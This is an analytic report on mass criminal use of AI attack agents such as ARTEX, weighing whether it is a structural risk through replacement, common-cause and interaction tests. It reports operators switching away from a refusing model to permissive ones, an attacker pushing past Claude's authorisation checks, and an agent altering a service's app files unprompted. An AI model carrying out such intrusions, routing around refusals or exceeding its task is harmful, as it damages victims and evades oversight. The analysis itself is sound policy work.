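# When mass misuse of AI attack agents by many actors becomes a structural risk

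## What is the worry about many people using AI attack agents?

AI attack agents are AI systems that, given a target and a goal, plan and carry out a computer intrusion with little further human direction. A state-backed group was using one by 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 ordinary criminals had them too, by connecting free software to cheap commercial AI models. One worry is what an expert could do with a very capable agent. Another is what happens when a great many people with little skill or money run such agents at the same time, each for their own ends.

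In a conventional targeted attack, a skilled team picks out one firm because it wants something the firm has or has been paid to attack it. The groundwork can take months, according to *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The team looks for the best route into the firm's systems and tailors the attack to its equipment, procedures and staff.

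In November 2026, the security company Check Point described several criminal operations after its researchers read the databases of ten badly secured installations of ARTEX, a tool that runs AI attack agents. In one campaign, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a criminal pointed the agents at 10 services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially and left them running for about two weeks. In another, the agents spent about five days on 13 sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games. A third began with 292 objectives connected with payment services. The criminal behind the iPhone campaign mostly checked in to ask about progress, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), and Check Point put the cost of the AI models at $700 to $1,500.

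Hundreds of people may be able to do the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with a publicly accessible ARTEX console. About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Some may belong to legitimate security testers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* cautions that a similar count did not show how many consoles were used for crime.

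An agent's operator is the person or group that sets its goal. A low-resourced operator has little skill, money or organisation, unlike a state service or an established criminal group.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through the same few stages, whoever carries them out. The NCSC guide calls them survey, delivery, breach and affect. In plainer words, the attacker finds a target, gets in, gains wider access and then takes data or money. (The guide counts getting in as two stages, and treats wider access as part of the last.)

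Attackers find a target by collecting whatever the organisation reveals about itself. They read its public pages and its employees' social media profiles, and scan its network to learn which software it runs and which services can be reached from outside.

Attackers need a weakness to get into a system, and some weaknesses are mistakes in software. A zero-day flaw is one that attackers exploit before a fix exists, while an n-day flaw has a published fix that not everyone has installed. When the NCSC guide appeared, zero-days cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and better-resourced attackers were their main users. But once such a flaw becomes public, people write reusable attacks for it, sometimes within days, and attackers of modest ability can then break into any system without the fix.

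Many weaknesses are more basic than either. The ARTEX agents got into systems through weak passwords, passwords written into the software itself and services that required no password. They also exploited flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server. Hardening means changing software, settings or services so that attacks fail more often or do less damage. Examples include installing the fix for an n-day flaw and replacing a default password.

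Attackers' first way in rarely leads straight to what they want, so they next try to widen their access, ideally by taking over an administrator's account. In the payments campaign, one agent found exposed credentials for a cloud storage account, which allowed changes to the files a cryptocurrency service used to distribute its iPhone apps. IT-Online reported that the agent altered one of those files, although no one had told it to attack the service's customers that way. Somebody later restored the original.

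These agents did worst at the last stage. The iPhone campaign yielded more than 300 of the digital certificates that developers use to sign apps so that phones will accept them, but only three passed all the checks for use. The payments campaign earned nothing, although some of its agents reported successful thefts because a server had returned the word "success". Since an agent can be good at breaking in but bad at stealing, the number of break-ins alone is a poor measure of losses.

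### What an agent does and what a framework adds

A language model on its own produces text. To attack anything, it needs other software to turn that text into commands, run them, feed the results back and track what remains to be done. An attack framework is software that does this for attacks, connecting AI models to security tools and coordinating several agents.

ARTEX is the main example. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator types a target and an objective in ordinary language. The framework splits the objective into smaller tasks and gives each to a specialised agent. The agents use existing security tools to examine the target and try to exploit what they find. ARTEX chooses each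 step based on the results of the last one, whereas older testing tools run through a fixed list of checks. A dashboard lets the operator follow the work and intervene.

The framework contains no AI model. Operators connect it to one of their choice, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek or Kimi, and can switch models. The only refusals Check Point saw came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator using it then moved to more permissive Chinese models. Refusals matter even less with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's control. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, expects a wider range of people, including malicious ones, to gain these capabilities as open-weight models approach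 the best commercial ones.

PentAGI is another open-source framework for penetration testers, besides ARTEX. Its coordinating agent directs researcher, developer and executor agents, according to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*.

Anthropic has argued that the framework around a model, meaning its code and tooling, will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers. Its evidence is a campaign that it disrupted in 2025. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself. The group used no more techniques than attackers whom Anthropic rates as a medium risk, but it differed from them in how it had arranged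 for an agent to link the techniques together. If Anthropic is right, a free framework matters a good deal, because it gives anyone the part that a skilled team previously had to build.

The FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 similarly said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, as quoted in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. But not all ARTEX users are novices. The known users include state-aligned groups, a criminal gang and at least one apparently lone attacker.

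The term "agent" also covers systems with different degrees of independence. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, said that AI had moved from assisting attackers to operating inside live intrusions. Defense One (2026) reported that a Check Point executive said at the time that this was not yet fully autonomous hacking. By November, the operators in Check Point's ARTEX cases were doing little more than setting goals, checking progress, choosing which model to use and occasionally adjusting priorities.

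### Misuse, accident and structure

Whether this is more than a crime wave depends on a distinction that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew some years before such agents existed, when both were affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Most writing on the dangers of AI at that time divided them into misuse risk, where someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, and accident risk, where an AI system does harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. The ARTEX campaigns belong under misuse, since criminals ordered the break-ins. Spider's Web contrasts them with an earlier case in which autonomous agents took unauthorised action against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because an experimental system behaved unexpectedly.

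*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the misuse and accident views of AI risk both look only at the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policies then target that step too, by punishing culprits, setting ethical guidelines for engineers and restricting plainly dangerous technology. The chain is often much longer and offers other places to intervene.

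They proposed a third view, which looks at how a technology changes people's environment and incentives. Structural risk comes from those conditions and would change little if any one person acted differently. Their example was the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. But on one prominent account, which historians still dispute, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

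The misuse, accident and structural views differ over how much the danger would fall if one person or organisation behaved differently. The misuse view focuses on a malicious individual and how policy might change that person's motives or access. The accident view focuses on an engineer who might have been more careful. A structural analysis starts by assuming that in many situations the danger would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

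A single event can have more than one kind of cause, so the distinction does not sort events neatly. One example is the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The apparent accident therefore had a structural cause, which better sensors alone would not have removed.

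Mass use of attack agents is hard to place in this scheme because every break-in has a culprit who intended it, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest examples of structural harm involve no obvious misuse. They did allow for such cases, though, by asking whether existing structures might be important causes of risks that at first look like plain misuse. One of the questions they listed for a structural analysis of any technology is whether it produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse". Dual-use capabilities serve both protective and harmful ends, and a penetration-testing framework that anyone can copy is a very clear example.

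Later classifications have mostly kept misuse and structural risk apart. The chapter on risks by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classes cyberattacks as malicious use and lists only effects on labour markets and human autonomy as systemic risks. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers build for agents, associates structural risk with the large-scale use of agents as imperfect substitutes for human operators, and judges such risks mostly theoretical. It appeared in March, four months before ARTEX was released, so its judgement is not evidence about what followed.

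### The claim and its rival

The worry is that once attack agents are cheap and easy to obtain, the total harm from intrusions will depend mainly on how many weak systems the agents can reach and how little each attempt costs, and hardly at all on any one operator's decisions. If that is right, stopping individual operators would barely reduce the harm, and it would be better to use a structural remedy, which changes conditions for all attackers or all targets.

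*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives part of the reasoning. When attackers can make attempts on a massive scale, even a low success rate is profitable, and more so as the cost of running models falls. The paper also argues that agents, besides making existing risks somewhat larger, bring systemic failures that could spread through infrastructure faster than people can respond. This is an argument about where the technology is heading. Cheap attempts are not always profitable, and the ARTEX campaign made no money.

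The history of ARTEX offers a small test of whether one person's change of behaviour would make much difference. The developer, whose change might have been expected to matter most, made the original project unavailable on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. Five weeks later, the FBI reported in an alert that the framework was still spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

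The opposing view is that this is ordinary crime in larger quantity, committed with the same methods as before, and that the right response is more of the usual policing and precautions. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division holds a similar position. OODA Loop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter* reports him saying that attacks still follow the same basic steps, only at "an incredible speed", and that traditional defences remain the best response. FBI officials gave similar advice in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, and added that organisations now have to install fixes more often because people are discovering flaws faster.

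Indiscriminate attacks are not new. In 2016, the NCSC guide told every organisation connected to the internet to expect them. It also described criminals using tools made for penetration testers, and found that these worked because victims had neglected basic precautions. Much of this also applies to ARTEX.

The untargeted attacks that the guide described, such as mass phishing emails and random scanning, tried the same thing on everybody. Only targeted attacks were adapted to a particular victim, which took people and time. The ARTEX agents did some of that work across a whole list of sites, choosing their next step at each one based on what they had found there, and the rival claim has to account for this difference. Attacks have also become faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first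 targeting to privileged access in under three hours. However, the traffic they generate is noisy and may set off alarms.

Both sides can accept these facts. THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) reported in August that the techniques were often familiar, but that speed and scale had changed and a much wider range of attackers now had access to sophisticated capabilities. Either side could cite this in its favour, and both would recommend hardening systems. They disagree about whether it is enough for each organisation to protect itself while the police pursue offenders, or whether someone has to change the conditions for everybody.

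The counterfactual question alone does not settle whether mass misuse of attack agents is a structural risk. Arresting one pickpocket barely changes the amount of theft in a large city, yet few people would call pickpocketing a structural risk. If mass misuse of attack agents is one, something besides the number of offenders must distinguish it from pickpocketing.

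## By what tests would widespread misuse count as a structural risk?

Pickpocketing would be structural if even mass arrests left the amount of theft about the same. But arresting half of a city's pickpockets would probably cut theft a good deal, even if arresting one would not, because a thief can work only so many crowds in a day and those still free cannot easily make up for those in prison. A large number of offenders makes a crime slow to police without making it structural.

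Three tests can help determine whether widespread misuse of AI attack agents is a structural risk. They are based on the distinction between misuse and structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew in 2019, but do not appear in their article. The replacement test is whether harm stays about the same after some attackers are gone. The common-cause test is whether shared conditions, such as the price of tools or the amount of unpatched software, explain the harm better than the attackers' motives do. The interaction test is whether one attack makes others easier or more damaging.

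These tests are all meant to show which kind of measure would reduce the harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also groups risks by the countermeasures that suit them. It defines structural risk much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, and adds that such risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. Under all of these tests, an operator who orders a break-in is still committing misuse. The tests are used to judge whether stopping misusers one at a time would do much good.

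### Replacement

Suppose 1,000 operators cause 10,000 intrusions in a year. If each causes ten, removing ten operators prevents 100 intrusions, or 1 per cent of the total. But if ten operators cause 80 per cent of the intrusions and the other 990 cause about two each, removing the ten most active prevents up to 8,000.

The real number may be lower because other operators can attack the targets that an arrested operator would have attacked. The table shows how many intrusions removing ten operators would prevent, depending on how many of their targets others attack instead.

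| Share of freed targets that others attack | Harm evenly spread | Ten operators cause 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8,000 |
| Half | 50 | 4,000 |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 800 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Arrests can look futile either because harm is spread evenly across many operators or because other attackers take over the targets of those arrested. Takeover is the stronger sign of a structural risk. If 1,000 operators each cause the same harm and nobody takes over the freed targets, removing 500 of them would still halve the harm, but if others take over all the targets, removing 500 might achieve nothing. The difference may not matter much in practice, because police are unlikely to catch 500 operators scattered across many countries. An even spread is then reason enough to look for another remedy.

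How much of an arrested operator's activity others take over depends on whether targets or operators' time is scarce. If there are far more weak systems than operators have time to attack, the remaining operators carry on as before, and the arrest reduces the total number of attacks. If operators are competing for a limited number of weak systems, others will soon find the ones the arrested operator would have attacked. Cheap agents push towards the second situation, because each operator can attack more targets without hiring anyone. But they also make more targets worth attacking, which has the opposite effect, so evidence is needed to tell which effect is larger.

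The measured effect of arrests also depends on when one counts intrusions. Arrests might reduce intrusions for three months, until newcomers using the same free software replaced the people arrested. A count after one month would make the arrests look successful, while a count after a year might show no effect. ARTEX spread after its developer withdrew it, which is an example of replacement among suppliers but only weak evidence about whether operators replace one another.

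### Common cause

The common-cause test uses reasoning familiar in medicine. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, separates the question of why one person falls ill from the question of why an illness is common in a population. One of its examples is blood pressure among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Within each group, individuals differed by about the same proportion, perhaps for much the same, mainly genetic, reasons. Yet high blood pressure was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads. Comparing civil servants with one another would not have explained this, because blood pressure was higher across the whole London group.

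A cause that affects everyone is especially easy to miss. Rose pointed out that if every person smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing lung cancer patients with healthy people would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. They would miss the effect of smoking because both groups would have smoked the same amount.

People who investigate intrusions one by one can make the same mistake. If they ask why an attacker broke into a particular firm, they will find an operator with a motive and perhaps a careless employee. But if every firm in the industry runs the same unpatched software, comparing the victims with competitors that weren't breached will not reveal the software's effect. Investigators would have to compare the industry before and after a fix became available, or compare it with one that uses different software.

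Such comparisons also help separate conditions from motives. The wish for money is probably about as common this year as last year, so it can't explain a sudden rise in intrusions, but a fall in the cost of running agents might. Motives sometimes change for many people at once, as when a war begins. If the extra attacks then almost all hit one side's organisations, motive would be the better explanation and the rise would fail the common-cause test.

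Rose connected his two questions to two ways of preventing disease. A high-risk strategy identifies and protects the people most likely to fall ill. A population strategy tries to lower everyone's risk, including that of people whose risk is already small. He argued for the second because many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 were individually the least likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had 78 per cent of all births and 51 per cent of the babies with the condition. Mothers of 40 and over, who faced by far the highest risk, had only 13 per cent of the babies with the condition. Small reductions across a whole population can also add up. Rose calculated from an American heart study that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about 30 per cent fewer deaths attributable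 to blood pressure.

For intrusions, Rose's patients correspond to the organisations that agents might attack. A high-risk strategy would give extra protection to, say, hospitals with poor security. A population strategy would make the default settings safer in software that everyone uses. Which works better depends on where the harm falls. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of ways to reduce smoking, notes that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases arise within it. Similarly, if ten operators cause most of the intrusions, arresting them can be more efficient than a population strategy.

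Rose thought health services could usually pursue both strategies, although he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes that make a disease common. He also saw that population measures are unpopular because they offer little to each participant, since most would have stayed well anyway, and because success means that an illness doesn't occur. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes an "individualising pull" in prevention, a tendency for attention and money to go to the people who seem most likely to benefit. A similar pull is likely in computer security. An arrest gives the police a culprit to show the public, while a firm that replaces a default password will probably never know whether this stopped an attacker.

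Some population measures also carry risks. Rose had few worries about removing an unhealthy exposure, such as smoking, but wanted good evidence of safety before doctors gave healthy people something new. He cited a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Removing default passwords is like stopping smoking, but installing a new security program on every computer in a country is more like giving everyone the drug, because a rare fault could do more damage than the attacks the program was meant to stop.

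The medical analogy fails in one important respect because attackers adapt. One person's better diet does not raise another person's risk of heart disease, but if half the firms in an industry harden their systems, attackers may turn to the other half or look for different weaknesses in the hardened firms. Total intrusions would then fall by much less than half, even though the hardened firms would be safer.

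Attackers' adaptation can also help defenders. An operator who attacks for profit may give up if too few attempts succeed to cover the cost of using the AI models. Firms that had done nothing would then benefit too, and hardening half the industry might cut intrusions by more than half. A trial of a hardening measure should therefore count attacks on all firms, including those that did not take part, because counting only attacks on participants would not show whether attacks had moved elsewhere or stopped altogether.

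### Interaction

One intrusion can make another easier, because passwords stolen in the first may give attackers access to other systems. Pickpocketing lacks this effect, so when pickpockets steal 10,000 wallets, the loss is roughly the value of 10,000 wallets.

A rough measure of this is *r*, the average number of further intrusions that each intrusion makes possible. If *r* is the same for the further intrusions and is less than one, 10,000 original intrusions lead to a total of 10,000 ÷ (1 − *r*). The total is about 11,100 if *r* is 0.1, 20,000 if it is 0.5, and 100,000 if it is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, the total keeps growing until the attackers run out of suitable targets or defenders change something. Attacks can also make each other more damaging, for example if many victims need the same few repair specialists in the same week, but *r* does not measure that.

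Policing can still work when intrusions interact. If each intrusion leads to others, preventing one also prevents those that would have followed, so catching a prolific operator becomes more valuable unless a replacement appears. But interaction also means that any one person controls or intends less of the harm. An operator who sells stolen passwords may not know what the buyers will do with them, and a firm setting its security budget has little reason to count the damage that passwords stolen from it might do to other firms.

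The three tests can give different answers. If ten operators cause most of the harm and all of them use the same unpatched flaw, the replacement test supports arresting them, while the common-cause test supports fixing the flaw. Either measure would work, so the choice depends on cost, speed and how soon others would take the operators' place. Misuse is harder to deal with when operators are easy to replace and each relies on a different weakness, because neither arrests nor any single fix would achieve much. The case for treating mass misuse as a structural risk would be strongest if operators were easy to replace, a few shared weaknesses accounted for much of the harm and attacks led to further attacks.

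### Many small harms or one very large one

The harm discussed so far builds up over thousands of attacks. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also covers technology that would let one person do enormous damage. Bostrom suggests that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless states greatly strengthen preventive policing and global governance. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Ordinary computer crime falls far short of this threshold, but his types of vulnerability are still useful because the remedy depends on how the harm is distributed.

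In what he calls a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is disastrous. His example is a more severe version of global warming. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can bring it about. Here he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. (His other two types concern powerful states with reasons to strike first, and inventions with a hidden danger that nobody intended to release.)

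Mass misuse of attack agents partly resembles both Type-1 and Type-2b vulnerabilities in Bostrom's classification. As with global warming, a Type-2b case, many people each do a limited amount of damage, and money is a common motive. But Type-2b depends on incentives that appeal to a large part of the population, and most people would not break into a company's computers even if it paid. The spread of a dangerous capability to a willing minority is closer to Type-1. Type-1 also includes incidents that each do only moderate harm by Bostrom's standards, if they are so easy to cause that a great many would occur.

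If the harm is the sum of many small damages, reducing the average damage is enough. Bostrom notes that in the case of global warming, the authorities can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. If one person can cause a catastrophe, the authorities have to stop everyone who would try. Suppose hardening makes 99 of every 100 attempted intrusions fail, and operators make 10,000 attempts, so 100 succeed. If each success costs a small firm a few thousand dollars, hardening has worked well. But if each could cut off a country's electricity, 100 successes would be a disaster, and the electricity system would also need protection designed on the assumption that some attackers will get in.

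Reducing the number of dangerous people also does less good when each of them can do great harm. Bostrom estimates that halving the number who want mass destruction would lower the Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. From a million deaths to the whole of humanity is nearly four such steps. Halving the number of dangerous people offsets only about 0.3 of a step, so it would make the difference between disaster and survival in roughly 8 per cent of the range. With ordinary crime, by contrast, halving the number of equally active offenders halves the harm if nobody replaces them.

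This exposes a weakness in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche comparison. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, explains that dealing with the slope may be better because many people could set off the avalanche and stopping all of them would be very hard. That is true of a disaster that needs only one trigger, but most intrusions are not like that, so stopping half of them could be well worth doing.

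Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 is surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, though he doesn't reach an overall verdict on whether states should do it. He thinks most Type-2b problems would not need such measures, except for an invention that made it much easier to scale up criminal enterprises. Attack agents are an obvious candidate. But hardening software is much easier than protecting a city from a nuclear bomb, so the case for watching everyone is weaker here, at least until cheaper protections have failed.

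The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive. He had yet to see anyone produce a series of data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison or computer hacking. He also worried that reasoning from extreme and very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. It is fair to ask for the same kind of data on attack agents. A rising number of attempts would not show that small groups were becoming more destructive, since most attempts may fail. Showing that would require several years of figures on the harm done by each operator or small group.

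### Is the category worth having?

Some people who work on AI risk think that sorting it into accidents, misuse and structure does more harm than good. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) criticized the choice between accident and misuse as a way to describe existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He argued that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the disaster, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world. He thought the more likely culprits were somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He considered most existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change, but said that people who want to draw such distinctions should spell out exactly what they mean.

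*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, including one that is also an accident or misuse risk. One of its examples is the pressure on researchers to publish AI models that other people then use to spread misinformation. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural, but one can ask how far changing people's incentives would reduce a particular risk. One of its writers later went further, commenting that the categories mostly add a confusing abstraction. The writer argued that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or bad incentives, often a mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what it means for a risk to be "mostly" one of them.

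This criticism is largely right about the label. No number marks the point at which harm has stayed "about the same" after an arrest, and people could argue over whether a 30 per cent fall was enough. But even if nobody uses the word "structural", a government still has to choose between spending its next million dollars on investigators and spending it on fixing widely used software. Knowing that other attackers moved in on 70 per cent of the freed targets helps more with that choice than knowing which category the risk belongs to.

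Another objection is that calling a crime structural excuses the criminals. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Krueger's post, said "structural" sounded to him as if no particular person or organisation had been in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point about how the word comes across, but still believed "structural risk" was often the better description. He feared that without the term, people would conclude that AI developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

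Who is to blame and where to intervene are separate questions. A burglar who climbs through an open window is as guilty as one who breaks a lock, even if telling everyone to shut their windows would prevent more burglaries than catching him. Looking at structure can also show that others are at fault. For example, a manufacturer that sold thousands of devices with the same default password may have been negligent, and an inquiry into only the attack agent's operator would miss that.

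Punishment can also be a structural remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that new norms need, among other things, "the political means to credibly punish noncompliance". An arrest removes one operator, whom another may replace, but a lasting rise in the chance of arrest changes the incentives for every operator, including possible replacements. If governments stopped prosecuting because they considered the risk structural, they would make conditions easier for all attackers.

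## Who was using AI attack agents in 2026, and how much harm did they do?

Applying the replacement test requires knowing how many operators there are and how much harm each of them does. Governments and security companies published plenty of figures about AI attack agents in 2026, but most count other things, such as copies of a tool, servers or failed logins. We can tell fairly well from these figures who was using the agents, but much less about what the victims lost.

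### From single campaigns to a shared tool

The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 succeeded in only a "small number of cases", according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026). People set the objectives, reviewed the model's output and stepped in at key decisions.

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a lone attacker got much further, breaking into nine Mexican government agencies and reaching 400 million tax, vehicle, patient, electoral and civil registry records. Check Point described the case in its July report. The attacker moved through the agencies' networks using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its Claude model write and run software. Claude Code produced and ran about three-quarters of the commands that controlled the compromised computers. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the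 stolen data and identify the next targets, then fed the results back into Claude. The attacker met some resistance from Claude, including requests for proof of authorisation, but this only caused delays.

Handling so much data would normally take a team of analysts, so the agents made up for a lack of staff. They may not have made up for a lack of skill, since someone working alone can still be an expert. The number of records also overstates the number of victims. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of them must appear in the data several times.

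Attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026, soon after its release. GitHub users copied the project more than 12,000 times before its developer withdrew it in October (figures from the monitoring company Datadog, cited in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems*, 2026). The security company Infrawatch saw intrusions surge that month and the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, then claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026).

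The FBI's alert of 13 November listed targets in ten industries, including finance, defence, health care and law, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The alert did not name any hospital or government department that ARTEX users had breached, as IBTimes UK pointed out, so the list may make the breaches sound more widespread than they were. The FBI assessed that ARTEX was particularly good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives supplier portals, older services and tools for sales staff as examples. Many organisations neglect the same kinds of system, which is some evidence of a common cause.

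Reports of better-known victims followed in late November. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*, an ARTEX attack forced the European Commission to shut down two staff applications, one for personnel matters and one for medical claims. Infosecurity Magazine also includes the Commission among reported ARTEX cases. TechRadar also reported that unidentified attackers had stolen data from the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies, apparently with ARTEX among their tools. This report needs more confirmation, especially because the same article dates ARTEX's release a year too early.

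### Counting installations

The best-documented count of ARTEX consoles is from Censys, which found 1,465 machines, or about 815 without the identically configured ones. The FBI put the number at more than 1,600 for early November. The Vanguard USA, citing The Record, traces that figure to Censys too. A slightly later scan might explain the difference, since the number of servers was growing.

The number of criminal operators could be well below 815 or well above 1,600, because both figures count installations rather than people. One operator can run many machines, as the identical configurations suggest, and several people can share one. Legitimate testers run some of the consoles, and others may never have been used in an attack. An internet scan also misses every installation behind a firewall or in a private network, which is why the FBI thought the total was probably much higher.

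According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Censys found that 155 of the machines, or 10.6 per cent, also ran other software it classes as a threat. Some of this software is for controlling computers after a break-in, but the category also includes ScopeSentry, a program for finding and scanning an organisation's systems. The developer of ARTEX also maintains ScopeSentry, and an honest tester might well install both. Another 32 machines had openly readable folders containing tools for different stages of an attack, which is more suspicious.

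The same scan found CyberStrikeAI, a competing framework, on 70 of the ARTEX machines. Adding up separate counts for ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI would count some operators two or three times. In November, India's computer emergency team described one such operator, a group it calls Crafty Falcon, which used all three against financial and cryptocurrency firms.

Two counts of ARTEX consoles differ by a few hundred, but internet scans can produce much larger gaps, even for devices that are easier to identify. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* compares counts of a type of industrial controller that anyone could reach over the internet. Censys found 4,148 worldwide at the end of July, while Flare's own scans over the same period found 1,610. Flare, which sells security monitoring, considers neither count wrong and attributes the gap to choices of method that companies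 rarely explain.

George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, gave a far larger number in December, saying that people were using 12,000 versions of the tool (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). His figure probably comes from the 12,000 copies on GitHub, which users can make with a click and need never run or change. Infrawatch looked for modified versions in circulation and found a little over 130.

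### Novices, criminals and state groups

Mynavi News (2026) describes four operators who were active between May and August 2026. CrowdStrike learned a good deal about them because they had left their attack frameworks in publicly readable folders. One broke into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina and took login details and medical records, using one agent to supervise and another to carry out the work. Another chose more than 20 targets around the world and broke into government bodies in two countries. A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage attack with a single command and took data on corporate customers from an American maker of customer-management software.

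The remaining operator was the least skilled and had only a limited grasp of basic security. This person collected 819 "skills" (ready-made instructions for an AI agent) from public sources and had Claude Code use them to break into government and private organisations. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike as concluding that the main barrier to running such campaigns on a larger scale is the operator's token budget, or how much use of an AI model the operator can afford, rather than "engineering complexity".

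This is the clearest evidence that an agent can substitute for skill, but it concerns one person. CrowdStrike also found these four operators because they were careless, so they are unlikely to be typical. More careful operators may be more skilled on average, and novices who tried the same thing and failed would have attracted little attention. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that agents were turning basic intrusion into something anyone could buy. Its warning that low-skilled attackers might work on the scale of organised gangs or state-backed groups was a forecast for the following 12 months.

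Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts, which the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic compared the accounts' behaviour with a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and found that the least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It attributes this small difference to AI now doing technical work that people once had to understand for themselves.

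The narrow gap may also mean that the number of techniques is a poor measure of ability, since several users whom Anthropic rated as low-risk used more techniques than the state-sponsored espionage group. Most of the 832 users were not running attack agents. About two-thirds had used Claude to write malicious software, and only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Four-fifths had used Claude Code, which can run commands by itself, but many of them apparently used it as a programming assistant.

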